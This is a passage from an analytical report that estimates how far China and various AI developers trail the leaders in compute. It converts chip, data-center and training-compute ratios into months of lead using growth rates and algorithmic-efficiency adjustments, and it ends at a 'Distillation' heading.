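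Past production is also a poor guide to how many chips Huawei can make. RAND reported that Huawei had used proxies to obtain processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, enough for the equivalent of about a million H100s. An analyst who treated chips made with those dies as evidence of China's own manufacturing capacity would overestimate its future supply. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* finds that the best US chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and projects that they will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

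### The Horinger data center

Analysts can observe some of China's domestic compute in overhead images. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a study of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, and estimated that it had 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, up from 19,000 and 42 megawatts in June 2025.

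Epoch AI's estimate starts with satellite images. Epoch AI treats a building as running when it is structurally complete and colored smears appear over its cooling fans, a sign that the fans are turning. Cars parked in front or vapor above the cooling towers are further evidence. The size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers can draw, and the type of chip determines how much computing that power provides. For a building due in 2028, Epoch AI starts from a reported capacity of 100,000 chips and multiplies by 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use in the area.

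A site's compute depends heavily on which chips it uses. Horinger provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, but would provide about 690 with H100s and 1,210 with GB200s. An analyst who saw only the buildings and assumed they held Nvidia chips would overestimate Horinger's compute by a factor of 1.4 to 2.5.

Satellite images do not show who is using the chips. The data center company VNET runs a site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, that is larger than Horinger, with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes its chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance". This uncertainty covers more compute than Pilz and Khan's central estimate for all of DeepSeek.

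Comparing the largest sites helps show how large a training run each country could attempt in one place, but it doesn't measure the lead between developers. The Ulanqab site, at about a tenth the size of Colossus 2, is a better choice for this comparison than Horinger.

### The unit

H100-equivalents and B300-equivalents measure processing speed, which matters most for training. Serving users often depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read stored data. Pilz and Khan's gap is 10 to 1 in processing speed but 6.2 to 1 in memory bandwidth, and using the smaller figure shortens the lead by about four months.

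Nvidia's H20 chip is the main reason to be careful with these estimates. Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic speed to comply with US export rules but gave it about a fifth more memory bandwidth than the H100. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which are equivalent to 224,000 H100s by arithmetic speed and about 1.8 million by memory bandwidth.

Counting chips without adjusting for their speed makes the gap look much smaller. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, or only about three times as many. CSIS points out that the gap in computing power is wider because the American chips are faster. By ChinaTalk's count, the average foreign chip that China bought legally is equivalent to less than a quarter of an H100.

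The number format can matter as much as the type of chip. For chips made in 2026, the Institute for Progress estimates a US advantage of 21 to 1 in 8-bit arithmetic and 49 to 1 in 4-bit, a coarser format in which Nvidia's newest chips are much faster. Choosing one format over the other changes the estimated lead by six or seven months. Both ratios are also higher than the other estimates because they count only one year's production, not the older chips that both countries already have.

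Other recent estimates of the national ratio fall in between. Parrack (2026) gives 9 to 1 in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, and Dan Wang gives about 7 to 1 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. There are so many ways to count that the difference between 7 and 9 is too small to be a disagreement.

### What Chinese developers say

In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that US compute was probably "one to two orders of magnitude" greater than China's. He added that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. A ratio between 10 and 100 converts to a lead of 17 to 40 months. Only the bottom of Lin's range agrees with Pilz and Khan's central estimate. But Lin may have been thinking of the gap in R&D compute, which is wider than the gap in total compute if serving customers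 takes up a larger share of chips in China than in the United States.

Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese news site 36Kr in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that compute constrains Chinese labs, especially start-ups.

Such remarks are useful because the speakers know their own chip supply, but they also have reasons to misrepresent it. Emphasizing a shortage makes a developer's models look more impressive, and a developer that has smuggled chips will not mention them. American companies have interests too. Nvidia would benefit from looser export controls, and Blablová and Rahman quote its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that China is "right behind us".

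### What the November 2026 rule could change

On November 19, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies' rental of chips abroad. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies now need a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. Officials had little information about these rentals before the rule. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese companies rent chips abroad.

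The market reacted within days. Stan (2026) reported in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Asian data centers were looking for American customers for their capacity. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

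If the rule ended all foreign rental, ChinaTalk's total for China would fall from 2.8 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Any ratio that assigns compute to its users would rise by a factor of nearly 1.6, adding three or four months to the lead. That is close to an upper limit, since enforcement is unlikely to be complete. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December, Rhodium Group compares a deal-making approach with strict enforcement and considers a middle course more likely than either. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

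The national average hides large differences between developers. A company that owns most of its chips would lose little, while one that rents nearly all of them could lose most of its R&D compute. Moonshot appears to depend heavily on rented chips. According to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*, the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to rented chips.

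## Choosing the growth rate that turns a gap into months

A tenfold compute gap is a lead of 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year, but 30 months if it grows 2.5-fold. Epoch AI reports both rates on a dashboard it updated in November 2026. The compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, while the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. An analyst who uses the chip figure to convert a tenfold gap between training runs will therefore overstate the lead by about a year.

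### Where the four- to fivefold figure comes from

In 2024 Epoch AI plotted the logarithm of training compute against release date for several groups of models and fitted straight lines, whose slopes give the yearly growth. One group was notable models, which have over 1,000 citations, a record on a recognized benchmark, historical importance or many users. Another was frontier models, which were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

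| Group | Period (to May 2024) | Growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | from 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier models | from 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5 | 3–10 |
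| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 5 | 4–6 |
| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7 | 5–10 |

Training compute for language models grew 9.5-fold a year because they started far below the largest AI models of other kinds and were catching up. They reached the same level around mid-2020, when GPT-3 appeared. After that, training compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year.

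Growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the chips already available, so developers could scale up quickly. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

The rate depends on how the analyst fits the line. The 4.2-fold rate for frontier models leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers recent growth to 3.3-fold. For the largest language models, allowing the trend line to jump as well as bend gives 6.7-fold growth instead of 5-fold. A tenfold gap is a lead of 23 months at 3.3-fold growth and 15 months at 6.7-fold.

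Epoch AI also checked whether growth of four- to fivefold a year, starting from GPT-3, would have predicted the training compute of later models. Fourfold growth gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by GPT-4's release and fivefold gives 3 × 10²⁵, and the estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. The range also fits Google's Gemini Ultra. This is a weak test, because both models were in the data used to derive the range. An analyst with only the data from before GPT-3 would have had to choose a rate between threefold and sevenfold a year.

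Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. At those rates, a tenfold gap equals a lead of 15 to 20 months. The uncertainty grows in proportion to the lead, so it doubles for a hundredfold gap. Few closed models released since early 2025 have a compute estimate, as Epoch AI notes, so the evidence for the last year and a half is thin.

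### What has driven the growth, and why it may slow

Training compute has grown because developers have used more chips, run them for longer and bought faster ones. For frontier models since 2018, Epoch AI estimated that the number of chips grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold and chip speed 1.41-fold. Multiplied together, these give 3.6-fold growth a year. The same study measured 4.2-fold growth directly, and the figures differ because each estimate covers a slightly different set of models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest.

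Training compute has grown faster than supercomputer performance partly because training runs have become longer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip each grew 1.6-fold a year. If training time also grows 1.5-fold a year, the compute used in the largest runs can grow 3.8-fold a year.

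Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a developer fixes much of the hardware and method at the start while both keep improving elsewhere. Suppose a run has to finish on a certain date. Starting it earlier gives it more time, but with older chips and algorithms. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at threefold a year and the improvement in chips' performance per dollar at 1.35-fold, which together make 4.05-fold. The value of a run lasting *T* years is then proportional to

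$$T \times 4.05^{-T}, \qquad \text{which is largest at} \qquad T = \frac{1}{\ln 4.05} \approx 0.71 \text{ years, or 8.6 months.}$$

Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

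Buying more chips takes more money, and Epoch AI asks whether developers can keep financing training costs that rise 3.5-fold a year. Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. Investors still lent nearly the full amount for the project, much of it before the company's revenue surged in 2026.

Chip supply may become a tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach around 80 percent within five. After that they could grow only as fast as total supply. For supply to grow fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every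 year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

None of this changes a look-back lag measured today, but an estimate of the catch-up time will be too short if the follower runs into one of these limits.

### Chinese and other models in January 2025

Epoch AI's January 2025 comparison found that training compute grew 2.9-fold a year for the largest Chinese language models and 4.8-fold for the largest from elsewhere. Epoch AI started with a database of 2,361 models and kept only those that had been among the ten largest in their own group, Chinese or non-Chinese, when they were released. It then removed everything except language and multimodal models released since 2018, leaving 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Filtering by size first excluded the small language models from before 2020, whose rapid growth would have made the trends too steep.

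Using only the largest model to date in each group gives 3.1-fold growth for China and 4.2-fold for the rest, so the gap in growth rates narrows but remains. Chinese models may also be missing from the data, because Epoch AI's staff have more trouble finding documents in Chinese, though they think this matters little at the frontier.

The rates also depend on whether the trend line has a breakpoint, a date at which it may bend or jump. Epoch AI compared candidate lines using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes complexity. When two lines scored almost equally well, it chose between them by how well they predicted held-out data, and then by simplicity. This gave a line with a bend in October 2021 for the Chinese models and a straight line for the others.

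Always choosing the fit with the lowest BIC score would have been just as defensible. Under that rule, the Chinese trend jumps in April 2021 and then grows 3.5-fold a year, while the other trend changes slope in December 2019 and then grows 4.3-fold a year. Using these fits shortens the catch-up time from two years to one and a half.

### Matching the growth factor to the gap

Fleets, chip sales and budgets have their own growth rates, most of them lower than the rate for training runs.

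| Quantity | Growth factor | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier language models' training compute | 5 | since 2020 |
| OpenAI's fleet, in H100-equivalents | about 4 | 2024 and 2025 |
| World stock of AI chips, in H100-equivalents | about 3 | 2025 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | since 2024 |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4 | as of November 2026 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3 | as of November 2026 |

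The 2.5 is the growth rate of new chip sales, not of the world's chip stock. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023 before slowing. After that surge, each year's sales were large compared with the chips already installed, so the stock grew faster than sales did. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold, the stock's growth will gradually fall to the same rate. Sales growth may have slowed further, although Epoch AI says the evidence isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

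Computing power can grow faster than spending because chips get cheaper for the same speed. Performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, so tripling spending in a year would buy about 4.5 times as much computing power, close to the growth of OpenAI's fleet in 2025. The conversion is less reliable over short periods. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that rental prices had risen about 30 percent that year.

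The next table shows how much the growth factor matters for gaps of different sizes.

| Compute ratio | 2.5-fold growth | 3-fold growth | 4-fold growth | 5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 months | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 25 months | 20 months | 17 months |
| 30 | 45 months | 37 months | 29 months | 25 months |

For the tenfold gap that Pilz and Khan project between the top five American and Chinese developers, the best growth rate to use is fourfold a year, because the leaders' fleets have been growing at about that rate. This gives a lead of 20 months. The elevenfold gap is between the two countries' total compute, so the threefold annual growth of the world stock suits it better than the rates for training runs. It converts to 26 months at threefold growth, compared with 18 to 21 at the training-run rates. Threefold is still an approximation, because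 the American stock may not have grown at the same rate as the world's.

The growth rate of agent capacity, not of computing power, should be used to convert a gap in the number of AI agents that two fleets can run into months. Epoch AI found that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold.

### OpenAI's fleet and Anthropic's

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had an estimated 1.46 times as much compute as Anthropic. At fourfold annual growth this is a lead of 3.3 months, so OpenAI's fleet would have reached Anthropic's year-end size around late September. Using the 4.5-fold growth of OpenAI's fleet in 2025 gives 3.0 months, and threefold growth gives 4.2. The growth factor therefore changes the answer by only about a month, and the uncertainty about the size of the fleets matters much more.

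| Assumption | Ratio | Lead at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Published medians | 1.46 | 3 months |
| OpenAI at the bottom of its range, Anthropic at the top | 0.73 | Anthropic ahead by 3 months |
| OpenAI at the top of its range, Anthropic at the bottom | 2.6 | 8 months |
| 90 percent range if the errors are independent | 0.93–2.3 | Anthropic ahead by under a month, to OpenAI ahead by 7 months |
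| Cloud services' compute treated alike for both | 1.6–1.8 | 4–5 months |
| Cloud spending in 2025 | 2.4 | 8 months |

The second and third rows are unlikely, because both estimates would have to be badly wrong in opposite directions. The power figures for both companies come from OpenAI. If they include cooling as well as computers, both fleets are smaller than estimated, but their ratio is about the same. OpenAI may also have understated its rival's capacity, which would make the true lead shorter. Overall, OpenAI was probably ahead, by between zero and seven months.

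Epoch AI's estimates of 384,000 and 209,000 H100-equivalents put the ratio a year earlier at 1.84, or a lead of five months. Part of the apparent narrowing may come from a change of method. Epoch based its estimate for Anthropic at the end of 2024 on cloud spending, but its estimate for OpenAI on power supply. Using spending for both makes the ratio 2.4 and the lead nearly eight months. Anthropic's spending grew only slightly faster than OpenAI's in 2025 (2.7-fold against 2.4-fold).

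### DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4

Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about 50 times the 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. The formula converts that ratio to 2.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year, 2.8 years if it grows fourfold, and 2.6 years at the middle of that range.

An analyst can also measure the lag from release dates, without a growth factor, by finding the first model that used as much training compute as V4-Pro. By the central estimates, that was GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on April 24, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*, so the look-back lag is at least 3.1 years.

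Most of the difference comes from the dates. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, more than nine months before V4-Pro's release. Subtracting the formula's 2.6 years from Grok 4's launch date gives about the end of 2022. The lag from then to V4-Pro's release is 3.4 years.

That estimate is now longer than the direct lag, because GPT-4 used more than twice V4-Pro's compute. The leaders jumped past V4-Pro's level in a single step, whereas a smooth trend would have crossed it about half a year before GPT-4. The direct lag is therefore a minimum, and measuring from the smooth trend would make it about 3.6 years. The small remaining difference comes from the growth rate, since compute grew only 3.9-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4.

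Both methods depend on uncertain estimates. If GPT-4 really used less compute than V4-Pro, the next candidate from another developer is Inflection-2, from November 2023, with a reported 10²⁵ FLOP, and the minimum lag falls to 2.4 years. For Grok 4, Epoch AI estimated 246 million H100-hours by scaling up what it knew about Grok-3, and it warns that xAI's statements are often vague. At the H100's 16-bit peak, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time implies a utilization of 57 percent, which is above the usual range. A utilization of 40 percent would give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and shorten the formula's lead by about three months. (If xAI did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, the higher figure is easier to believe.)

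The two totals also cover different stages of training. The V4-Pro figure leaves out post-training, while Grok 4's total includes reinforcement learning, which used as much compute as pre-training, according to TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier, posting record benchmark scores* (2025). Comparing pre-training alone halves the ratio and shortens the lead by five or six months.

V4-Pro's compute lag should not be treated as China's, because Epoch AI estimates that ByteDance's Doubao-pro took 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about two and a half times as much as V4-Pro. V4-Pro's compute lag also differs from its lag in ability, which *DeepSeek-V4* puts at only three to six months for reasoning.

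### When the leader and the follower grow at different rates

If two developers grow at different rates, the ratio between them changes every year and so does the lag. For a ratio that starts at *R*₀, with yearly growth of *g*<sub>L</sub> for the leader and *g*<sub>F</sub> for the follower, the values after *t* years are

$$R(t) = R_0 \left(\frac{g_L}{g_F}\right)^{t}, \qquad \text{lag}(t) = \text{lag}(0) + t\left(1 - \frac{\ln g_F}{\ln g_L}\right).$$

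The two fits to the Chinese data show how much this can matter.

| | Fit that Epoch AI chose | Fit with the lowest BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Growth, Chinese models | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Growth, other models | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Implied ratio, January 2025 | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Look-back lag, January 2025 | 16 months | 15 months |
| Catch-up time from January 2025 | 24 months | 18 months |
| Ratio two years later | 23 | 10 |
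| Look-back lag two years later | 24 months | 19 months |

In January 2025 the two fits gave nearly the same lag, but the lag grows by about four months a year under the first and by less than two under the second. The Chinese models never draw level under either fit. Reporting only "16 months behind" would leave out that the gap was widening.

Growth rates for single developers are even less certain, because they may be estimated from only two models. DeepSeek's pre-training compute rose from 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3 to 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro sixteen months later, or about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek would need nearly five years from V4-Pro's release to reach Grok 4's compute. Moonshot's pre-training compute rose three- to sevenfold in the year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3, depending on how many tokens it used for K3. At those rates, Moonshot would need one and a half to three and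 a half years to reach Grok 4's compute.

Sometimes a gap closes faster than average growth rates predict. In 2025, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic. If OpenAI's spending had then grown threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, the ratio would have fallen to about 1.7 by the third quarter of 2026. But by then Anthropic was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the whole of 2026. Even if OpenAI's spending was somewhat above its yearly average by the third quarter, the ratio was no more than about 1.4. Anthropic's spending grew much faster in 2026 than the fourfold rate, which is an average over several years. OpenAI's lead in chips may have narrowed less than its lead in spending, because Anthropic was paying high prices for short-term compute.

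## Allowing for better algorithms with effective compute

Developers keep finding methods and data that produce better models from the same amount of compute. A follower can therefore use techniques that the leader lacked, and will usually build a better model than the leader did with the same compute. Effective compute adjusts for these efficiency gains. A tenfold gap in training compute is a lead of about 18 months without this adjustment, but only 11 months if efficiency triples every year, which is the usual estimate.

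### Multiplying compute by efficiency

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference year:

$$E(t) = C(t) \times a^{\,t - t_0}.$$

*C*(*t*) is the training compute used at time *t*, *t*₀ is the reference year, and *a* is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. If *a* is 3, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with 2024 methods. Researchers usually call this growth algorithmic progress, but Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of it may come from better data.

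The idea came from research on image recognition. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) traces it to Hernandez and Brown, who found in 2020 that matching AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Hernandez and Brown had to rebuild old models to measure this. In 2022, Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to published results and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months.

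### A regression on 231 language models

Ho and colleagues applied the statistical approach to language models published between 2012 and 2023. They collected 231 models with published scores for predicting standard texts, and started from a scaling law that relates a model's loss to its number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{p}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{q}{D^{\beta}}.$$

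The other letters are constants that the regression estimates. Ho and colleagues then multiplied *N* and *D* by factors that grow every year, so a newer model counts in the fitted equation as larger and trained on more data than it really was. Compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, so *a* is the product of the two yearly factors.

They found that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes *a* about 2.7 (range 1.8 to 6.3), which most people round to three. The ten best-fitting versions of the equation, out of about 90, gave a similar central figure but a wider interval. Epoch AI's February essay gives a range of 1.5 to 64 after an update to the data.

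The regression covers only pre-training. It also assumes that all developers were equally efficient at any given date. Epoch AI calls this assumption clearly false, and it could bias the result in either direction. Developers also tended to adopt better methods and more compute at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The estimated rate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over nine years, but Ho and colleagues note that their data doesn't directly show a gain of even 10,000-fold.

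### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find where those 22,000-fold gains came from. They removed the modern components of a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM network with the Transformer, gave a predicted reduction of 21.7-fold, but the changes together achieved only 7.9-fold.

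Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer improved compute efficiency far more in larger training runs. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased. Its advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the experiments. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023, an early Transformer's advantage would be 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data, contributes another 3.7-fold gain at that scale.

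Together, they account for a 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the gain comes from these two changes. The total is sensitive to the extrapolation, which covers several orders of magnitude. Changing the difference between the two networks' scaling exponents by a quarter moves the total to anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold.

### Newer estimates

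The newest experiment gives a lower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired public model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, newer data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and newer designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Measured jointly, the reduction was about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, well below the 44-fold that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

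Patel and Han say their rate is below threefold because their runs were too small to benefit from improvements that work best at scale, and because they left out synthetic data and new data from human experts. However, careful data filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from nearly all their data.

A comparison of costs points to a similar rate. nanochat, a small open model, matches GPT-2's performance for $73 of training, against about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) suggests a rough division of this 600-fold saving: 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the algorithm and data gains reduce the FLOP needed, and together they come to 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. An analyst who has estimated compute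 from chips and utilization has already counted the two hardware gains, so *a* should exclude them.

Estimates from released models tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability from different dates and found that the compute needed for a given ability fell 2- to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. It calls this method quite unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites 3.22-fold, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75, but that estimate is based on the falling price of running open models rather than the cost of training them.

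Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithmic efficiency, including post-training, grows tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50 times. Its February essay gives a reason to doubt that rate. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so tenfold yearly growth would make it about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and the two models' designs don't differ nearly enough to explain that. Most of the gain would have to come from better data and larger scale.

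### From effective compute to a lag

Suppose the leader and the follower use equally efficient methods today. The leader has *R* times the follower's compute, so it also has *R* times the effective compute. The lag follows as it did for raw compute, except that each year back now divides the leader's total by *g* × *a* instead of *g*:

$$(g \times a)^{t} = R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{lag} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g + \ln a}.$$

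If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, a tenfold gap in compute is a lag of ln 10 / (ln 4.5 + ln 3), or about 0.9 years. Without the efficiency gains, the lag is 1.5 years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and at that rate a tenfold gap is a lag of one year.

| Efficiency growth per year | Basis | Lag for a tenfold gap |
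|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw compute only | 18 months |
| 1.57 | Small experiments with designs and data from 2019 to 2025 | 14 months |
| 2.1 | Extrapolation from experiments with LSTMs and Transformers | 12 months |
| 3 | Regression on 231 models | 11 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI's guess, including post-training | 7 months |

Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency gives a lag of 5 to 13 months. If efficiency triples each year, a twofold error in the compute estimates changes the lag by about three months, rather than the five or six months it would if algorithms did not improve. But the lag shrinks in the same proportion, so the estimate is no more precise.

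The lag compares the follower's current model with an earlier model of the leader's, so the relevant rate is how fast the compute needed to repeat an old result falls. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, estimated that rate directly. For each level of a benchmark index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year across levels and a weighted average of about 60-fold, but the estimates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

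A critic objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 had used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability, which made later models look too efficient. Leaving both out lowered the weighted average to 44 and did not change the median. Comparing just two releases can also give a misleading rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and, by Epoch AI's estimate, a fifth of the compute, which would imply that efficiency improves more than 200 million-fold a year.

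Scher expected a 20-fold catch-up rate for the following year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200. At a rate of 20, the tenfold gap would equal a lag of six months. These catch-up rates already include whatever followers gain by copying the leader or training on its outputs, so an analyst who uses one should not subtract those gains again.

### When better methods arrive late

Some of the leader's methods are secret, and a follower needs time to learn them. If the follower's methods are those the leader had *d* years ago, its effective compute is lower by *a* to the power *d*, and the lag becomes

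$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln R + d \ln a}{\ln g + \ln a}.$$

If the follower's methods are half a year behind the leader's, its lag for the tenfold gap rises from 0.9 to 1.1 years. The lag grows by less than half a year because the leader also had less compute half a year ago. A follower with the same compute as the leader would still be two and a half months behind with methods that old.

The same formula can be written as a weighted average of the raw compute lag and the delay in methods:

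$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln g \times (\text{compute lag}) + \ln a \times d}{\ln g + \ln a}.$$

With *g* at 4.5 and *a* at 3, the compute lag gets 58 percent of the weight and the delay *d* gets 42 percent. If *d* equals the compute lag, the efficiency estimate makes no difference. Using raw compute is therefore equivalent to assuming that the follower's methods are as old as its level of compute.

### Innovating and copying

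So far the follower has never been more efficient than the leader. But a company short of compute has more reason to use it efficiently. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether such companies could make up for a tenfold gap in compute. They could invent better methods, copy the leader's, or train on the outputs of the leader's models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

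Inventing methods doesn't always take much compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the papers that introduced them. A team with eight H100s could have run the experiments for about half of the innovations. Of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3, five were DeepSeek's own, though this count may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. The estimates leave out failed experiments and secret methods. The compute used per innovation has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

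The most valuable improvements may be harder for a follower to find. Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the methods that help most in large runs also take the most compute to discover and test. Epoch AI adds that leading companies pay researchers more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Pay at the two US companies is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also came up with the Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that innovation probably favors companies with more compute.

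DeepSeek does not stand out for efficiency in the data of Mertens and colleagues either. They estimate that it got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got about 60 times as much. (Microsoft's figure may owe a lot to its Phi models, which are small and trained largely on synthetic data.)

In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group as saying that Chinese developers reduced the complexity of attention calculations tenfold. That matters a great deal for long documents and for the cost of serving users. But attention took about an eighth of the arithmetic in V3's pre-training, so a tenfold reduction would have saved only about 11 percent of the total.

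Developers can copy each other's methods quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Reasoning models may have spread faster. Epoch AI mentions hearing that Anthropic reproduced the method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. These times understate the leader's head start because they count from the public announcement, and the leader will have had the method before then. After copying the method, the follower needs perhaps three more months for a training run.

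A delay of half a year is therefore plausible, but the evidence is also consistent with a few months or a year. Leaders also copy, especially from followers that publish their methods. Epoch AI doubts that copying helps followers enough to offset a tenfold gap.

### Distillation

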